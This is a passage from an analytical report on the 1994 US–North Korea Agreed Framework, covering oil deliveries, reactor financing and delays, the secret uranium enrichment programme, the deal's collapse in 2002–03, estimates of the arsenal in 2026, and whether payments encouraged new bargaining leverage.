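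The Sonbong equipment failed from 18 January to 26 April 1999. In the six months before, North Korea had reported burning an average of 10,700 tons there every two weeks. It reported 17,300 during the failure and 11,500 after the repair. A representative of the contractor said that burning 17,300 tons would have required all three boilers to run continuously near their record levels, whereas the plant normally used one or two. North Korean officials blamed a winter shortage of hydroelectric power and a leak from a storage pit. There had been no similar rise in the three previous winters, and KEDO had no way to check the leak.

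Over 14 weeks the unexplained extra comes to about 46,000 tons, nearly a tenth of a year's supply. Separately, the State Department acknowledged some evidence that North Korea had misused perhaps 5 per cent of the 1.5 million tons delivered by then, or 75,000 tons. Given that delivery total, the estimate probably predates the Sonbong failure. If North Korea diverted both amounts in full, they made up about 6 per cent of the oil it had received by July 1999.

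Neither KEDO nor its contractor found any sign of tampering, and the State Department said American intelligence methods gave it additional confidence. The possible losses were small and unrelated to plutonium, but they mattered mainly because the oil depended on votes in Congress, where the agreement already had many opponents.

### South Korean reactors under another name

The payers had to agree on a reactor design before anyone could discuss a price. Aoki writes that Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, seems to have preferred Russian reactors. Japan did not want Russian reactors nearby so soon after the Chernobyl accident, and South Korea wanted to supply its own.

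North Korea at first refused to accept reactors from the South. When it gave way, it insisted on calling them "American", because the technology had come from the United States, while South Korea wanted them called "Korean". The two sides settled on a technical description that avoided both words. In June 1995 Gallucci announced in Seoul that the project would consist of two reactors of the South Korean standard model, according to a transcript from the US government's information agency (USIA, *Gallucci*, 1995). The contract North Korea signed in December refers instead to a model of "advanced U.S.-origin design and technology", selected by KEDO.

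### Who paid for the reactors

South Korea offered to fund 70 per cent of the $4.6 billion, or about $3.2 billion, and Japan promised 116.5 billion yen, then worth about $1 billion. Nobody had promised the remaining $400 million or so. KEDO's list of contributions to the end of 2001 shows no American money for construction. Clinton administration officials pointed to the lack of American construction money when they argued in Congress that the allies were carrying most of the cost.

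South Korea also had its own reasons to pay. The project put South Korean engineers in daily contact with North Koreans, and Aoki reports that KEDO's first South Korean deputy director called it "a camouflaged inter-Korean dialogue". A 2006 Brookings paper argues that this contact helped the two Koreas understand each other even though the reactors were never finished.

The reactors were formally financed by a loan. According to a White House summary reproduced in USIA's *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995), North Korea was to repay the cost of each reactor without interest over the 20 years after that reactor was completed, with nothing due in the first three. It could pay in goods. Assuming a market interest rate of 6 per cent, the interest-free terms would have amounted to a gift of nearly half the price even if North Korea had paid every instalment. Some KEDO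 members doubted that it would repay anything.

How much did KEDO actually spend? Its report for 2001 contains four different totals for the reactor project, and they measure different things.

| Total at the end of 2001 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $684 million | The dollar value of what KEDO owed South Korean and Japanese lenders, after the won and the yen had fallen |
| $745 million | What KEDO had spent from those loans |
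| $794 million | The cost of work done so far, including about $50 million in unpaid invoices |
| $825 million | Contributions received, counting one South Korean loan of $45 million twice because a later loan repaid it |

The best measure of progress is the cost of the work done, which was $794 million, or about 17 per cent of the budget. KEDO added $331 million of that in 2001 alone, so the total had probably passed $900 million by mid-2002. South Korea had invested $1 billion by November 2003, according to PBS (2003).

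The budget did not cover upgrading North Korea's power grid, which could not have carried the output of even one of the new reactors. The State Department estimated in 1996 that an upgrade could cost $750 million, and Aoki puts it at more than $1 billion. North Korea repeatedly asked KEDO to provide the upgrade, but KEDO refused and offered only to help find commercial suppliers. North Korea never formally agreed to pay for it either, so KEDO could have delivered both reactors on time and North Korea would still have been unable to use them.

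### The Supply Agreement and its matched steps

KEDO and North Korea signed the Supply Agreement on 15 December 1995. It turned the Framework's general promises into a binding contract and tied North Korea's later obligations to stages of construction.

| Stage of the reactor project | What North Korea had to do |
|---|---|
| Throughout | Keep the freeze, remain in the NPT and cooperate on storing the spent fuel |
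| Signing of the Supply Agreement | Let the IAEA resume routine inspections at sites outside the freeze |
| A "significant portion" complete, before key nuclear components arrive | Comply fully with IAEA safeguards, including the account of its past plutonium |
| Key components for the first reactor begin to arrive | Begin sending the spent fuel rods abroad |
| First reactor complete | Begin dismantling the frozen plants |
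| Second reactor complete | Finish dismantling them |

The sequence gave both sides some protection. North Korea would not give up its fuel rods until the main parts of a reactor began to arrive, and KEDO would not ship those parts until inspectors were satisfied about the North's past nuclear activities. North Korea also had to sign a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States before American companies could supply any of the parts.

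The Supply Agreement's weakness was its dates. It set 2003 only as a target for delivery, and the parties were to agree on a delivery schedule in a separate protocol in 1997. KEDO lists eight protocols with North Korea, and none is a delivery schedule. Several of the others were also slow. The parties had planned to finish those on training and quality assurance in 1996 but signed them in 2000 and 2001. The White House summary mentions penalties for late payment but none for late construction.

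North Korea's main obligations depended on reactor construction, so each construction delay also postponed those obligations. This could happen without the United States missing a payment date, because there was no binding date.

### Why the reactors were late

Accounts give different dates for the start of reactor construction because the work began in stages. KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project* explains that the Korea Electric Power Corporation, the South Korean utility building the reactors, signed a contract for preliminary work in August 1997. Its workers then levelled a 60-metre hill at Kumho, on the north-east coast, and put in roads, housing, water and electricity. The main contract, with a base price of $4.182 billion, followed in December 1999. Excavation for the reactor buildings began in September 2001. KEDO (2002) marked the "first concrete" on 7 August 2002, and nuclear engineers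 usually count construction from that point.

| Step | Expected | Happened | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply Agreement | April 1995 | December 1995 | North Korea's objections to South Korean reactors |
| Work at the site | Autumn 1996 | August 1997 | North Korea's submarine incursion and South Korea's reaction |
| Main contract in force | No agreed date | February 2000 | Slow agreement on financing, with a short interruption after the 1998 missile launch |
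| Excavation | No agreed date | September 2001 | Earthworks, licensing and a shortage of workers |
| First concrete | No agreed date | August 2002 | Mostly ordinary construction time |

In September 1996 a North Korean submarine on a spying mission ran aground on the South Korean coast, and South Korean troops spent weeks hunting the men who came ashore. South Korea held up the reactor project until North Korea expressed regret at the end of December. Two of the protocols needed for work at the site followed in 1997, and the preliminary contract came that August.

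The rocket that North Korea fired over Japan on 31 August 1998 had a similar but shorter effect. Japan refused to sign the agreement on sharing the reactors' cost until November, a direct delay of about ten weeks. The launch may also have made Japanese politicians less willing to pay. KEDO then still needed more than a year to conclude its loans. It signed the South Korean one in December 1999 and the Japanese one on 31 January 2000, and the main contract took effect three days later.

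The payers also quarrelled among themselves. Japanese officials held up an environmental report because it called the waters off Kumho the "East Sea", the Korean name, instead of the Sea of Japan. The drafters settled on "Sea". Japan also hesitated over funding because it did not want to set a precedent for its own building rules when an American industry body asked for US standards for concrete anchors. The company that had supplied the turbines for the South Korean model plant declined to take part. At the end of 2001 KEDO had found a replacement but had not yet allowed it to buy materials.

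North Korea also withdrew about half of its 185 workers in a dispute over pay. Aoki dates this to 2001, but KEDO's report, written at the time, gives April 2000. KEDO brought in about 430 workers from Uzbekistan in 2001. This cost more than the pay rise would have, but some members wanted to show they would not give in to demands they thought unreasonable. The Uzbeks kept the most urgent work going, so the dispute may have caused little delay by 2002. It would have become serious later, because KEDO expected to need up to 4,000 North Korean workers at the peak.

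North Korea was responsible for roughly 20 months of delay, with about eight due to its objections to the reactor design, about ten to the submarine incursion and two or three to the rocket launch. The financing took 30 months from the start of preliminary work to the main contract. The payers were responsible for about 27 of those months, although the hill at Kumho had to be levelled regardless of the financing.

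South Korea took about five years from first concrete to build the first of the reactors used as the model. At that pace, the first reactor in North Korea would have been ready in 2007 at the earliest. It might have been ready at the end of 2005 without North Korea's 20 months of delay, or in mid-2005 without the payers' 27 months. Either side's delays alone were therefore enough to miss the 2003 target.

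### What each side still owed in mid-2002

By the summer of 2002 the freeze had held for more than seven years. The next table lists the main promises as they stood just before workers poured the first concrete for the reactors.

| Who promised | Promise | Due | Position in mid-2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, through KEDO | Two light-water reactors | Target of 2003 | Foundations dug, no concrete poured |
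| United States, through KEDO | 500,000 tons of oil a year | Each October | Delivered in full up to the 2001 oil year, usually late; the 2002 deliveries had begun in March |
| United States | Formal assurance against the threat or use of nuclear weapons | No date | No separate assurance given |
| Both | Lower barriers to trade and investment | January 1995 | Washington had eased some sanctions in 1995 and many more in 2000, but others remained |
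| Both | Liaison offices, then ambassadors | No date | Neither |
| North Korea | Freeze its plutonium plants | November 1994 | Kept |
| North Korea | Inspections at sites outside the freeze | December 1995 | Resumed in March 1996 |
| North Korea | Talks with South Korea | No date | On and off, with a meeting of the two leaders in June 2000 |
| North Korea | Steps toward a Korea without reprocessing or enrichment | No date | Reprocessing plant still in place, and an enrichment programme growing in secret |
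| North Korea | Full safeguards, removal of spent fuel, dismantling | Tied to reactor construction | Not yet due |

The inspections that resumed in 1996 went fairly smoothly. GAO (1998) reported that North Korea was cooperating at the inspected sites, but these were smaller and mattered less to its nuclear programme than the frozen plants.

On the visible promises alone, the United States was further behind. Its largest payment was certain to be years late, and the two countries had exchanged no diplomats. The lack of liaison offices is harder to attribute to one side, since both had to settle consular and technical questions before either office could open. North Korea had done most of what was already due, partly because the Framework left the country's hardest obligations until the end. The secret enrichment programme changes the comparison, because it went against a promise North Korea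 was supposed to be keeping all along.

The missing diplomatic steps would have cost far less than the reactors. Opening a liaison office did not require billions of dollars from Congress or an agreement by South Korea and Japan on a loan. These steps mattered a good deal if, as some scholars hold, North Korea valued the reactors chiefly as a pledge of a better relationship. But the Framework made the exchange of ambassadors conditional on "progress" on each side's concerns, and the United States had many, including North Korea's missiles.

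President George W. Bush took office in 2001 with doubts about the whole Framework. That June his administration adopted the aim of "improved implementation", according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). One obvious thing to improve was the inspectors' account of North Korea's past plutonium, which was unfinished and already about three years later than American officials had once expected. But in mid-2002 the reactor site at Kumho was still only an excavation, and under the agreed sequence North Korea could delay the inspections for several more years.

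## The secret enrichment programme and the end of the agreement

North Korea was buying equipment to enrich uranium while inspectors checked seals at Yongbyon and builders levelled the hill at Kumho. American officials saw signs of this from the late 1990s, and in October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret programme. Within five months, oil deliveries had stopped, the inspectors had left and North Korea had restarted the small reactor.

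### Why a centrifuge plant is hard to find

The best description of a North Korean centrifuge plant comes from Siegfried Hecker, the former Los Alamos director, who visited one at Yongbyon in November 2010. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes two halls, each about 50 metres long and 12 to 15 metres wide, together holding 2,000 centrifuges. Each centrifuge was about as tall as a man and 20 centimetres across.

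The plant's chief process engineer gave its capacity as 8,000 separative work units a year. A separative work unit measures the effort of sorting uranium-235 from uranium-238. To make one kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium from natural uranium, a plant must do about 200 units of work if it leaves 0.27 per cent uranium-235 in the waste, the figure the engineer gave. So the most weapons-grade uranium these halls could make was:

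8,000 units a year ÷ 200 units per kilogram = 40 kilograms a year

Hecker gives the same figure. The IAEA's rule of thumb is 25 kilograms per bomb, so the plant could have supplied enough material for one or two bombs a year while taking up about as much floor area as a supermarket.

The small reactor is far more conspicuous than a centrifuge plant with a similar output of bomb material. At full power it gives off 25,000 kilowatts of heat, and satellites can see the vapour from its cooling system. Reprocessing its fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that sensors can detect from some distance away. Commercial centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit of separative work. Even if North Korea's machines used four times as much, the whole plant would have drawn less than 200 kilowatts on average.

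The plant Hecker saw stood in the middle of Yongbyon's fuel fabrication site. He had visited the same building in February 2008 to confirm that North Korea had disabled the machinery it then held for making reactor fuel rods. His hosts said they had begun converting the building in April 2009 and finished a few days before his return. Analysts regularly studied satellite pictures of the complex, but nobody outside North Korea had noticed the conversion.

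Buying the parts for centrifuges is harder to hide, because sellers, customs officers and spies can all notice the orders. Hecker lists the special steel, strong aluminium alloys, ring magnets, bearings and frequency converters that centrifuges need, many of which North Korea probably had to import. Most of the evidence before 2010 therefore concerned purchases and foreign contacts, which revealed much about North Korea's intentions but not where the plant was or whether it worked.

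### What outsiders knew, and when

The most important foreign contact was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who built up Pakistan's enrichment programme with centrifuge designs copied from the European company URENCO and later sold the technology abroad. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in his 2006 memoir that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges.

The date of the deal is less certain. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Niksch, 2005), a briefing for the US Congress, cites Hwang Jang-yop, a senior North Korean party official who defected in 1997. Hwang testified that North Korea and Pakistan had agreed in summer 1996 to trade North Korean missile technology for Pakistani enrichment technology. Other information dates their cooperation to 1993, though the early dealings may have concerned only missiles. Hecker believes North Korea had been working on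 enrichment since the 1970s or 1980s but did not try to speed up the work until it dealt with Khan.

These dates affect how one judges North Korea's good faith. If it was already seeking centrifuges in 1993, it signed the Agreed Framework while planning a way around it. If Hwang was right, it had been under the freeze for nearly two years before it made the trade. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

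The next table separates what outsiders knew at each date from what they learned or inferred later. Most entries up to 2002 come from Niksch.

| Date | Known at the time | Learned or inferred later |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–99 | The Clinton administration learned of the dealings with Pakistan, and a Department of Energy report cited evidence of enrichment work | North Korea had stepped up its purchases abroad from early 1999 |
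| March 2000 | Clinton waived a legal requirement to certify to Congress that North Korea was not seeking enrichment | He kept the Framework going despite the evidence |
| Late 2001 | The CIA detected attempts to buy centrifuge materials "in large quantities" | North Korea was probably moving from research to a full-sized plant |
| December 2002 | The CIA projected two uranium bombs a year from 2005 | It remains unclear whether a plant of that size was running by 2005 |
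| 2003 | Libya gave up its nuclear programme, including uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process | Some of the gas reportedly came from North Korea, which told Hecker in 2010 that it produced its own |
| February 2007 | American intelligence agencies had become less confident about the programme | North Korea had a large plant three years later |
| September 2009 | North Korea told the UN Security Council that its enrichment experiments had succeeded | Its earlier denials had been false |
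| November 2010 | Hecker saw 2,000 centrifuges | North Korea had probably gained experience at another site first |

In 2002, the United States had good evidence that North Korea was buying parts for a large number of centrifuges, but it only inferred that an enrichment plant existed. Niksch records that Bush administration officials did not know where the plant was, or whether North Korea had built one. Estimates of its future output also varied widely. Two former officials said it could supply two or more bombs a year, while an intelligence official told the *Washington Post* in 2004 that it could supply as many as six.

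In February 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the intelligence official responsible for North Korea, told a Senate committee that US intelligence agencies had been highly confident in 2002 that North Korea was trying to acquire a production-scale capability, but now had only moderate confidence that the programme still existed. Critics of the 2002 decision took this as a retreat, although he did not withdraw the evidence of the purchases. The agencies had already been wrong about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and North Korean propaganda had been comparing the two cases since 2003.

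North Korea ended the argument about whether it had an enrichment programme by revealing a plant in November 2010. According to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*, staff at Yongbyon told Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy, about the plant when he visited early that month. Foreign Ministry officials in Pyongyang seemed surprised that he knew. Pritchard advised them to show it to international inspectors, or at least to Hecker, who arrived days later. Hecker (2010) wrote that he was not surprised the programme existed, but was stunned by its size and sophistication.

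The plant of 2010 had a capacity of 40 kilograms a year, enough for 1.6 bombs, which was close to the two bombs a year the CIA had projected in 2002. But it appeared five years after the CIA's date. The CIA may have overestimated how quickly North Korea could turn parts into a working plant, or an earlier plant may have gone undetected. Hecker noted that operators typically need much longer than North Korea had taken to get so many centrifuges running. He worried most about a second plant of equal or greater size, set up elsewhere to make bomb material. In 2018 outside analysts publicly identified a suspected one at Kangson, near Pyongyang.

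### Whether the Framework banned enrichment

The freeze covered only "graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities", so it did not apply to a centrifuge plant. The Framework dealt with enrichment through a separate promise by North Korea to "consistently take steps" to implement the 1992 declaration against reprocessing and enrichment plants.

The two Koreas had also agreed in that declaration to inspect each other, but only at places both sides accepted and under rules a joint commission would write. North Korea rebuffed the South's attempts to arrange inspections in 1992, and none took place. The Framework revived the pledge two years later but added no way to check it.

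The American case that North Korea broke the agreement rests mainly on this pledge, because buying centrifuges is inconsistent with working toward a Korea without enrichment. North Korea also had no power reactor that used enriched uranium, and the Supply Agreement's reactors were years away, so it had little civilian reason to build an enrichment plant and even less to hide one. The NPT permits enrichment for peaceful purposes if the IAEA can inspect it, but a secret programme to make bomb material would violate the treaty, which the Framework required North Korea to remain in.

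A more explicit ban may also have existed. Niksch reports that Clinton administration officials described a "confidential minute" to the Framework that barred North Korea from building new nuclear facilities elsewhere in the country. If the minute was that broad, a centrifuge plant outside the listed sites would have violated it.

For years, North Korea defended itself mainly by falsely denying that it had an enrichment programme. It had a better argument about American conduct. The reactors were far behind schedule, and the United States had never issued the formal assurance against nuclear attack that the Framework promised. The Arms Control Association notes, however, that in October 2000 the two governments declared that neither had hostile intent toward the other. Fifteen months later, President Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil". A leaked Pentagon review then listed it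 among the countries the United States should be ready to use nuclear weapons against, and in September 2002 the White House published a strategy that emphasised pre-emptive attack.

This shows that both governments were failing to keep the agreement's political promises by the time they met in October 2002. It does not excuse North Korea's purchases, which had accelerated in 1999, before Bush took office.

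A narrower argument for North Korea, based on the wording, is that the negotiators treated the 1992 declaration as a goal to reach over time, so falling short of it in 2002 was not yet a breach in itself. The declaration also banned reprocessing plants, yet the Framework let North Korea keep its own, sealed but intact, until the new reactors were finished.

That reading works for the old reprocessing plant but not for a new enrichment programme, which took North Korea further from the goal. The fairest conclusion is that North Korea kept the plutonium freeze but broke its promise about the 1992 declaration. The Framework had no dispute procedure or scale of penalties for such a partial breach, so each government could decide for itself how serious the breach was and how many of its own commitments to stop honouring. A compute quota that listed particular data centres and covered everything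 else with a general promise could lead to the same dispute.

### The collapse, step by step

James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, went to Pyongyang in early October 2002 and told his hosts that the United States knew about the enrichment programme. The Americans understood Kang Sok Ju, a senior Foreign Ministry official, to have confirmed it the next day. Niksch dates the exchange to 5 October and the Arms Control Association to 4 October. Washington announced the admission on 16 October. North Korea replied publicly on 25 October that it had told Kelly only that it was entitled to possess nuclear weapons and even more powerful weapons.

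The two versions are closer than they seem, because a defiant claim to a right can sound like a confession, especially through interpreters. From the summer of 2003, North Korea insisted more and more forcefully that it had no enrichment programme and that nobody had admitted to one. Hecker heard the same denial on all six of his visits before 2010. China, Russia and South Korea came to doubt the American account, which made it harder for Washington to organise joint pressure.

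On 14 November the KEDO board, at the American government's request, suspended oil deliveries starting in December. The oil was the only payment that North Korea was receiving regularly. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the plants, which had been frozen for eight years. Over the next two weeks its staff broke the IAEA's seals and disabled the cameras, and monitoring ended when the last inspectors left on 31 December.

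According to Niksch, Bush administration officials admitted that the strength of this response surprised them. They had stopped a payment for the plutonium freeze because of a dispute about uranium, and North Korea's most obvious reply was to end the freeze.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it owed only one more day because it had served the rest before suspending its 1993 withdrawal. The treaty's members have never settled whether that was valid. North Korea said it was leaving because of the loss of the oil and an alleged American plan for a pre-emptive nuclear attack.

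North Korea restarted the small reactor in February 2003. It then moved the 8,000 spent fuel rods out of storage and said it had reprocessed all of them that year. In January 2004 it showed Hecker a sample that looked to him like plutonium metal, though he could not confirm this without tests. By the end of 2004 American officials thought North Korea had probably reprocessed most or all of the rods and might have made four to six bombs. In February 2005 North Korea declared itself a nuclear-armed state.

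The reactor project took longer to end. KEDO suspended construction in December 2003, initially for a year, although a State Department spokesperson had already said there was "no future for the project". KEDO cancelled the project in May 2006. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Hecker writes that the plutonium came from the rods that the Agreed Framework had kept in storage.

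### The case for ending the deal and the case against

John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, had opposed the Framework before the intelligence arrived. He later called the enrichment findings "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. He belonged to a wider group that Niksch places around Donald Rumsfeld at the Pentagon and in Vice President Dick Cheney's office. The group wanted to isolate North Korea and hoped that its government would collapse. Other officials, mainly in the State Department, wanted to try negotiation first.

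Bolton was eager to end the agreement, but he may still have been right to do so. The United States was paying tens of millions of dollars a year for oil to keep North Korea from making plutonium for bombs, while North Korea prepared to enrich uranium for them instead. If the payments had continued, North Korea might eventually have had uranium bombs, free oil and two new reactors. It would also have had the spent fuel rods to bargain with until the reactor parts arrived. And an administration that ignored a secret nuclear programme would have struggled to get more money for the deal from Congress.

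The case against starts from the difference between the two threats at the end of 2002.

| | Plutonium | Uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb material | 25–30 kilograms in the stored rods, not yet separated | None that outsiders knew of |
| Plant | Intact, at a known site | Location unknown, perhaps not yet assembled |
| Time until bomb material was ready | Months | Two to five years, on most American estimates |
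| Monitoring | Inspectors living on site | None |

North Korea's plutonium was thus the more immediate danger, and inspectors had it under control. Hecker makes this argument in his book *Hinge Points* (2023), which treats the autumn of 2002 as the first of several moments when Washington made a political choice without properly weighing the technical risks. In his view, the Bush administration gave up the restraints on a real plutonium programme to punish a uranium programme that was still years from producing a bomb. The Arms Control Association also faults the administration for using the intelligence as a reason to leave the agreement when it could have demanded an end to the enrichment work. Kelly raised the programme in Pyongyang, but he had not gone there to negotiate terms for stopping it.

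Hecker has the stronger argument about the order of events. By 2010 he estimated that North Korea had 24 to 42 kilograms of plutonium from the small reactor, enough for four to eight simple bombs, and most of it had become available only after the inspectors left. Cutting off the oil did not visibly slow enrichment. The administration could have taken the less drastic step of halting the reactor project while it kept buying oil and pressed for access to the enrichment programme. The reactors were worth more to North Korea than the oil but were years from completion, so stopping them would have been a major loss without immediately removing its reason to keep the inspectors.

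This would less clearly have kept North Korea from getting the bomb. The country may already have had enough plutonium from before 1992 for one or two weapons, and it might have refused any inspection of its centrifuges. On the CIA's projection, it would have begun making uranium bombs in 2005. If the hall Hecker saw was its first large plant, it would have started around 2011. Preserving the freeze might therefore have delayed the production of more bomb material by two to eight years after 2003. That delay was worth the price of the oil, but negotiators would have had to use it to close the uranium route as well.

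### North Korea's arsenal in 2026

North Korea has now tested six nuclear devices, and outsiders can estimate the size of its arsenal only roughly. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces* puts it at about 60 warheads in January 2026, with enough material for at least 90. The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) reports higher figures from South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back. The lowest estimate comes from the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, in Gulf Times' *Why North Korea’s nuclear arsenal is a growing worry*, and the highest from Lee, a South Korean defence analyst, in Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*.

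| Who made the estimate | Warheads |
|---|---|
| Grossi, IAEA | "A few dozen" |
| Trump | 57 |
| SIPRI | About 60 assembled, material for at least 90 |
| Ahn, South Korea's defence minister | 80–120 |
| Lee, South Korean defence analyst | 130–150 |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things, since a government with material for 90 warheads may have assembled only 60. Most of the difference comes from uncertainty about uranium. SIPRI's yearbook puts the possible stock of highly enriched uranium at 330 to 1,860 kilograms at the start of 2025, compared with about 40 kilograms of separated plutonium. The uranium would be enough for 13 to 74 bombs at 25 kilograms each, and the plutonium for five to eight. Lee's breakdown leans even more towards uranium, with 115 to 131 uranium warheads and 15 to 19 plutonium ones.

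Uranium enrichment, which the Agreed Framework did not monitor, probably supplies most of North Korea's arsenal today. The freeze still looks valuable, because North Korea could plausibly have had 15 to 60 bombs by the end of 2003 if it had gone on building its larger reactors. SIPRI's figure for 2026 is 60 warheads, the top of that range.

North Korea is expanding enrichment quickly. In June 2026 Kim Jong Un visited a new plant that the IAEA has since identified as a second enrichment facility at Yongbyon. Van Diepen (2026), in *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles*, cites one expert's estimate that it holds about 4,600 centrifuges and another's that it could make 100 to 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least four to eight bombs. If the centrifuges performed no better than those of 2010, they would make about 92 kilograms a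 year, so producing 200 kilograms would require machines roughly twice as good. North Korea could also use some of the capacity to make reactor fuel.

The IAEA recognised the building by matching state media photographs of Kim's visit with satellite pictures taken during construction, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). It also saw signs that an annex at Kangson, built in 2024, had begun enriching uranium in January 2026. Builders started work on an extension to another Yongbyon plant in mid-September and had finished its exterior by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) identifies the plant being extended as the site's original enrichment plant, the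 one Hecker saw in 2010.

Yongbyon's plutonium facilities may be expanding too. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex*, reported on 3 December that work had begun on a large building next to the main reactor, probably in response to Kim's call for more nuclear material. The building's exact purpose is unknown. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, so it has to follow these developments through satellite images and published sources.

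## Whether payment encouraged North Korea to create new bargaining leverage

Some critics of the Agreed Framework argued that paying North Korea to stop one threat encouraged it to build another. On this view, the underground sites, missiles and centrifuges that alarmed Washington after 1994 were partly a response to the oil and reactors offered in the deal.

The charge is that North Korea began or revived a dangerous activity because earlier payments led it to expect another, and that it would otherwise have left the activity alone. North Korea clearly asked for as much as it could get for giving up things it already had, but that makes a deal more expensive without creating a new threat. If the charge is true, North Korea's demands for money should date from after 1994. It should also have let potential buyers see the activity, and stopped when someone met its price.

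Four episodes between 1996 and 2012 allow a rough test.

| Episode | What alarmed the United States | What North Korea wanted | What it received | What the United States obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumchang-ri, 1998–99 | A huge underground excavation | $300 million, later 1 million tons of food | A potato project with 100,000 tons of food, and 500,000 tons of other food aid | Two visits to empty tunnels |
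| Missile exports, 1996–2000 | Sales to Iran, Syria and others | $1 billion a year | No money, but some relief from sanctions for a pause in tests | No end to exports, but no long-range tests from 1999 to 2006 |
| Yongbyon, 2007–08 | A nuclear test and a working reactor | Energy aid and better relations | About 600,000 tons of fuel oil or its equivalent by December 2008, out of 1 million promised | A shutdown and partial disabling of the plutonium plants |
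| Moratorium, 2012 | An enrichment plant, and the prospect of more tests | Food aid | Nothing, although the United States had offered 240,000 tons | A promise that lasted about six weeks |

### Food aid and the tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998, news reports revealed that American intelligence agencies had found a large excavation at Kumchang-ri, north-west of Yongbyon, and suspected that it would house a nuclear plant. *Kumchangni*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the excavation's volume as 400,000 cubic metres, enough for a reactor the size of the unfinished one at Taechon. A South Korean opposition politician predicted that the site would supply plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. North Korea denied any nuclear purpose. Some members of Congress threatened to cut off the money for fuel oil.

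North Korea first asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect the suspect site. It dropped the demand for cash but reportedly sought a million tons of food in the final talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. In a joint statement on 16 March 1999, the two governments announced that American experts would visit in May and that American charities would help North Korea grow potatoes. GAO's *U.S. Bilateral Food Assistance to North Korea Had Mixed Results* (2000) explains that the potato project came with 100,000 tons of American food for people working on public projects. The charities estimated the first potato harvest at 3,000 tons, although the seed might have yielded at least 8,400.

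American food aid to North Korea for 1999 reached 600,000 tons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. Besides the food for the potato project, Washington announced 100,000 tons within a week of the agreement to open the site and 400,000 tons on 17 May, the day before its inspection team set out. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* values the 600,000 tons at about $300 million. By that estimate, North Korea would have received in food the price it originally asked for opening the site.

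That valuation looks too high. *Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2008) lists 695,194 tons of American food worth $222 million for fiscal year 1999, or about $320 a ton. At that rate the 600,000 tons were worth about $190 million, and the 100,000 tons in the potato project about $32 million. North Korea would probably have received much of the food anyway. It was suffering a famine that had killed hundreds of thousands of people, and the United States had pledged 500,000 tons the year before, when there had been no inspection.

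Food was almost certainly part of what the United States gave North Korea for access to a suspected arms site, although the Clinton administration insisted that it had paid nothing. Its spokesman James Rubin said that Washington gave food in response to need and "not on the basis of any other consideration", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea to Open Suspected Arms Site to the U.S.* (1999). But the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Move Closer on Site Access* reports that unnamed officials had "clearly connected" food and access in December 1998. American officials also told GAO that the North Koreans saw the potato project as something they had received for the inspection, and a Congressional Research Service report described at least 500,000 tons of new food as part of the bargain.

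Benjamin Gilman, the Republican who chaired the House committee on foreign relations, worried at the time that North Korea and other countries would "begin charging the United States for ensuring their compliance with international agreements".

The 14 Americans who went to Kumchang-ri spent two days measuring the tunnels. Almost all were bare rock, and the team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to the State Department report reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The department concluded that the site did not suit a plutonium reactor and was poorly designed for reprocessing, although substantial changes could have made it usable. A second team found the complex still empty in May 2000. Sceptics pointed out that satellite images had shown extra vehicles and people there before the first visit, but removing equipment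 would not have changed the shape of the tunnels.

North Korea therefore received food for letting visitors see an underground site. This suggests that a country under a freeze can profit from looking suspicious, but it is much weaker evidence that North Korea excavated the site in order to be paid. American intelligence had found the site without North Korea's help, and outsiders never established its purpose. A government planning to sell access might have been expected to draw attention to the site, though it could also have assumed that American satellites would notice it.

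### A billion dollars a year for missile exports

North Korea demanded a larger payment for ending its missile exports, and Washington never paid it. Whitehair's *Chronology of U.S.–North Korean Missile Diplomacy* traces the demand to the two countries' first missile talks, in April 1996, when North Korea reportedly wanted the United States to replace the lost export income. State media repeated the demand in June 1998. By March 1999 press reports put it at $3 billion over three years, and in July 2000 North Korean negotiators in Kuala Lumpur asked for $1 billion a year.

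The Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Missile Update* (2000) cites a State Department estimate that North Korea made nearly $1 billion from missile sales over the previous decade. North Korea was therefore asking each year for about ten times its average annual missile revenue. This overstated what it would lose by stopping, and a party paid to accept a compute quota might also overstate its losses.

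Wagner's *U.S.-North Korea Missile, Terrorism Talks Resume* quotes Robert Einhorn, the chief American negotiator, as refusing to give North Korea "cash compensation for stopping what it shouldn't be doing in the first place". He offered instead to move step by step toward normal economic relations. The distinction between cash and other benefits was partly presentational, since lifting sanctions can also be worth a lot of money. But it let Washington offer something without agreeing that North Korea was entitled to income from missiles.

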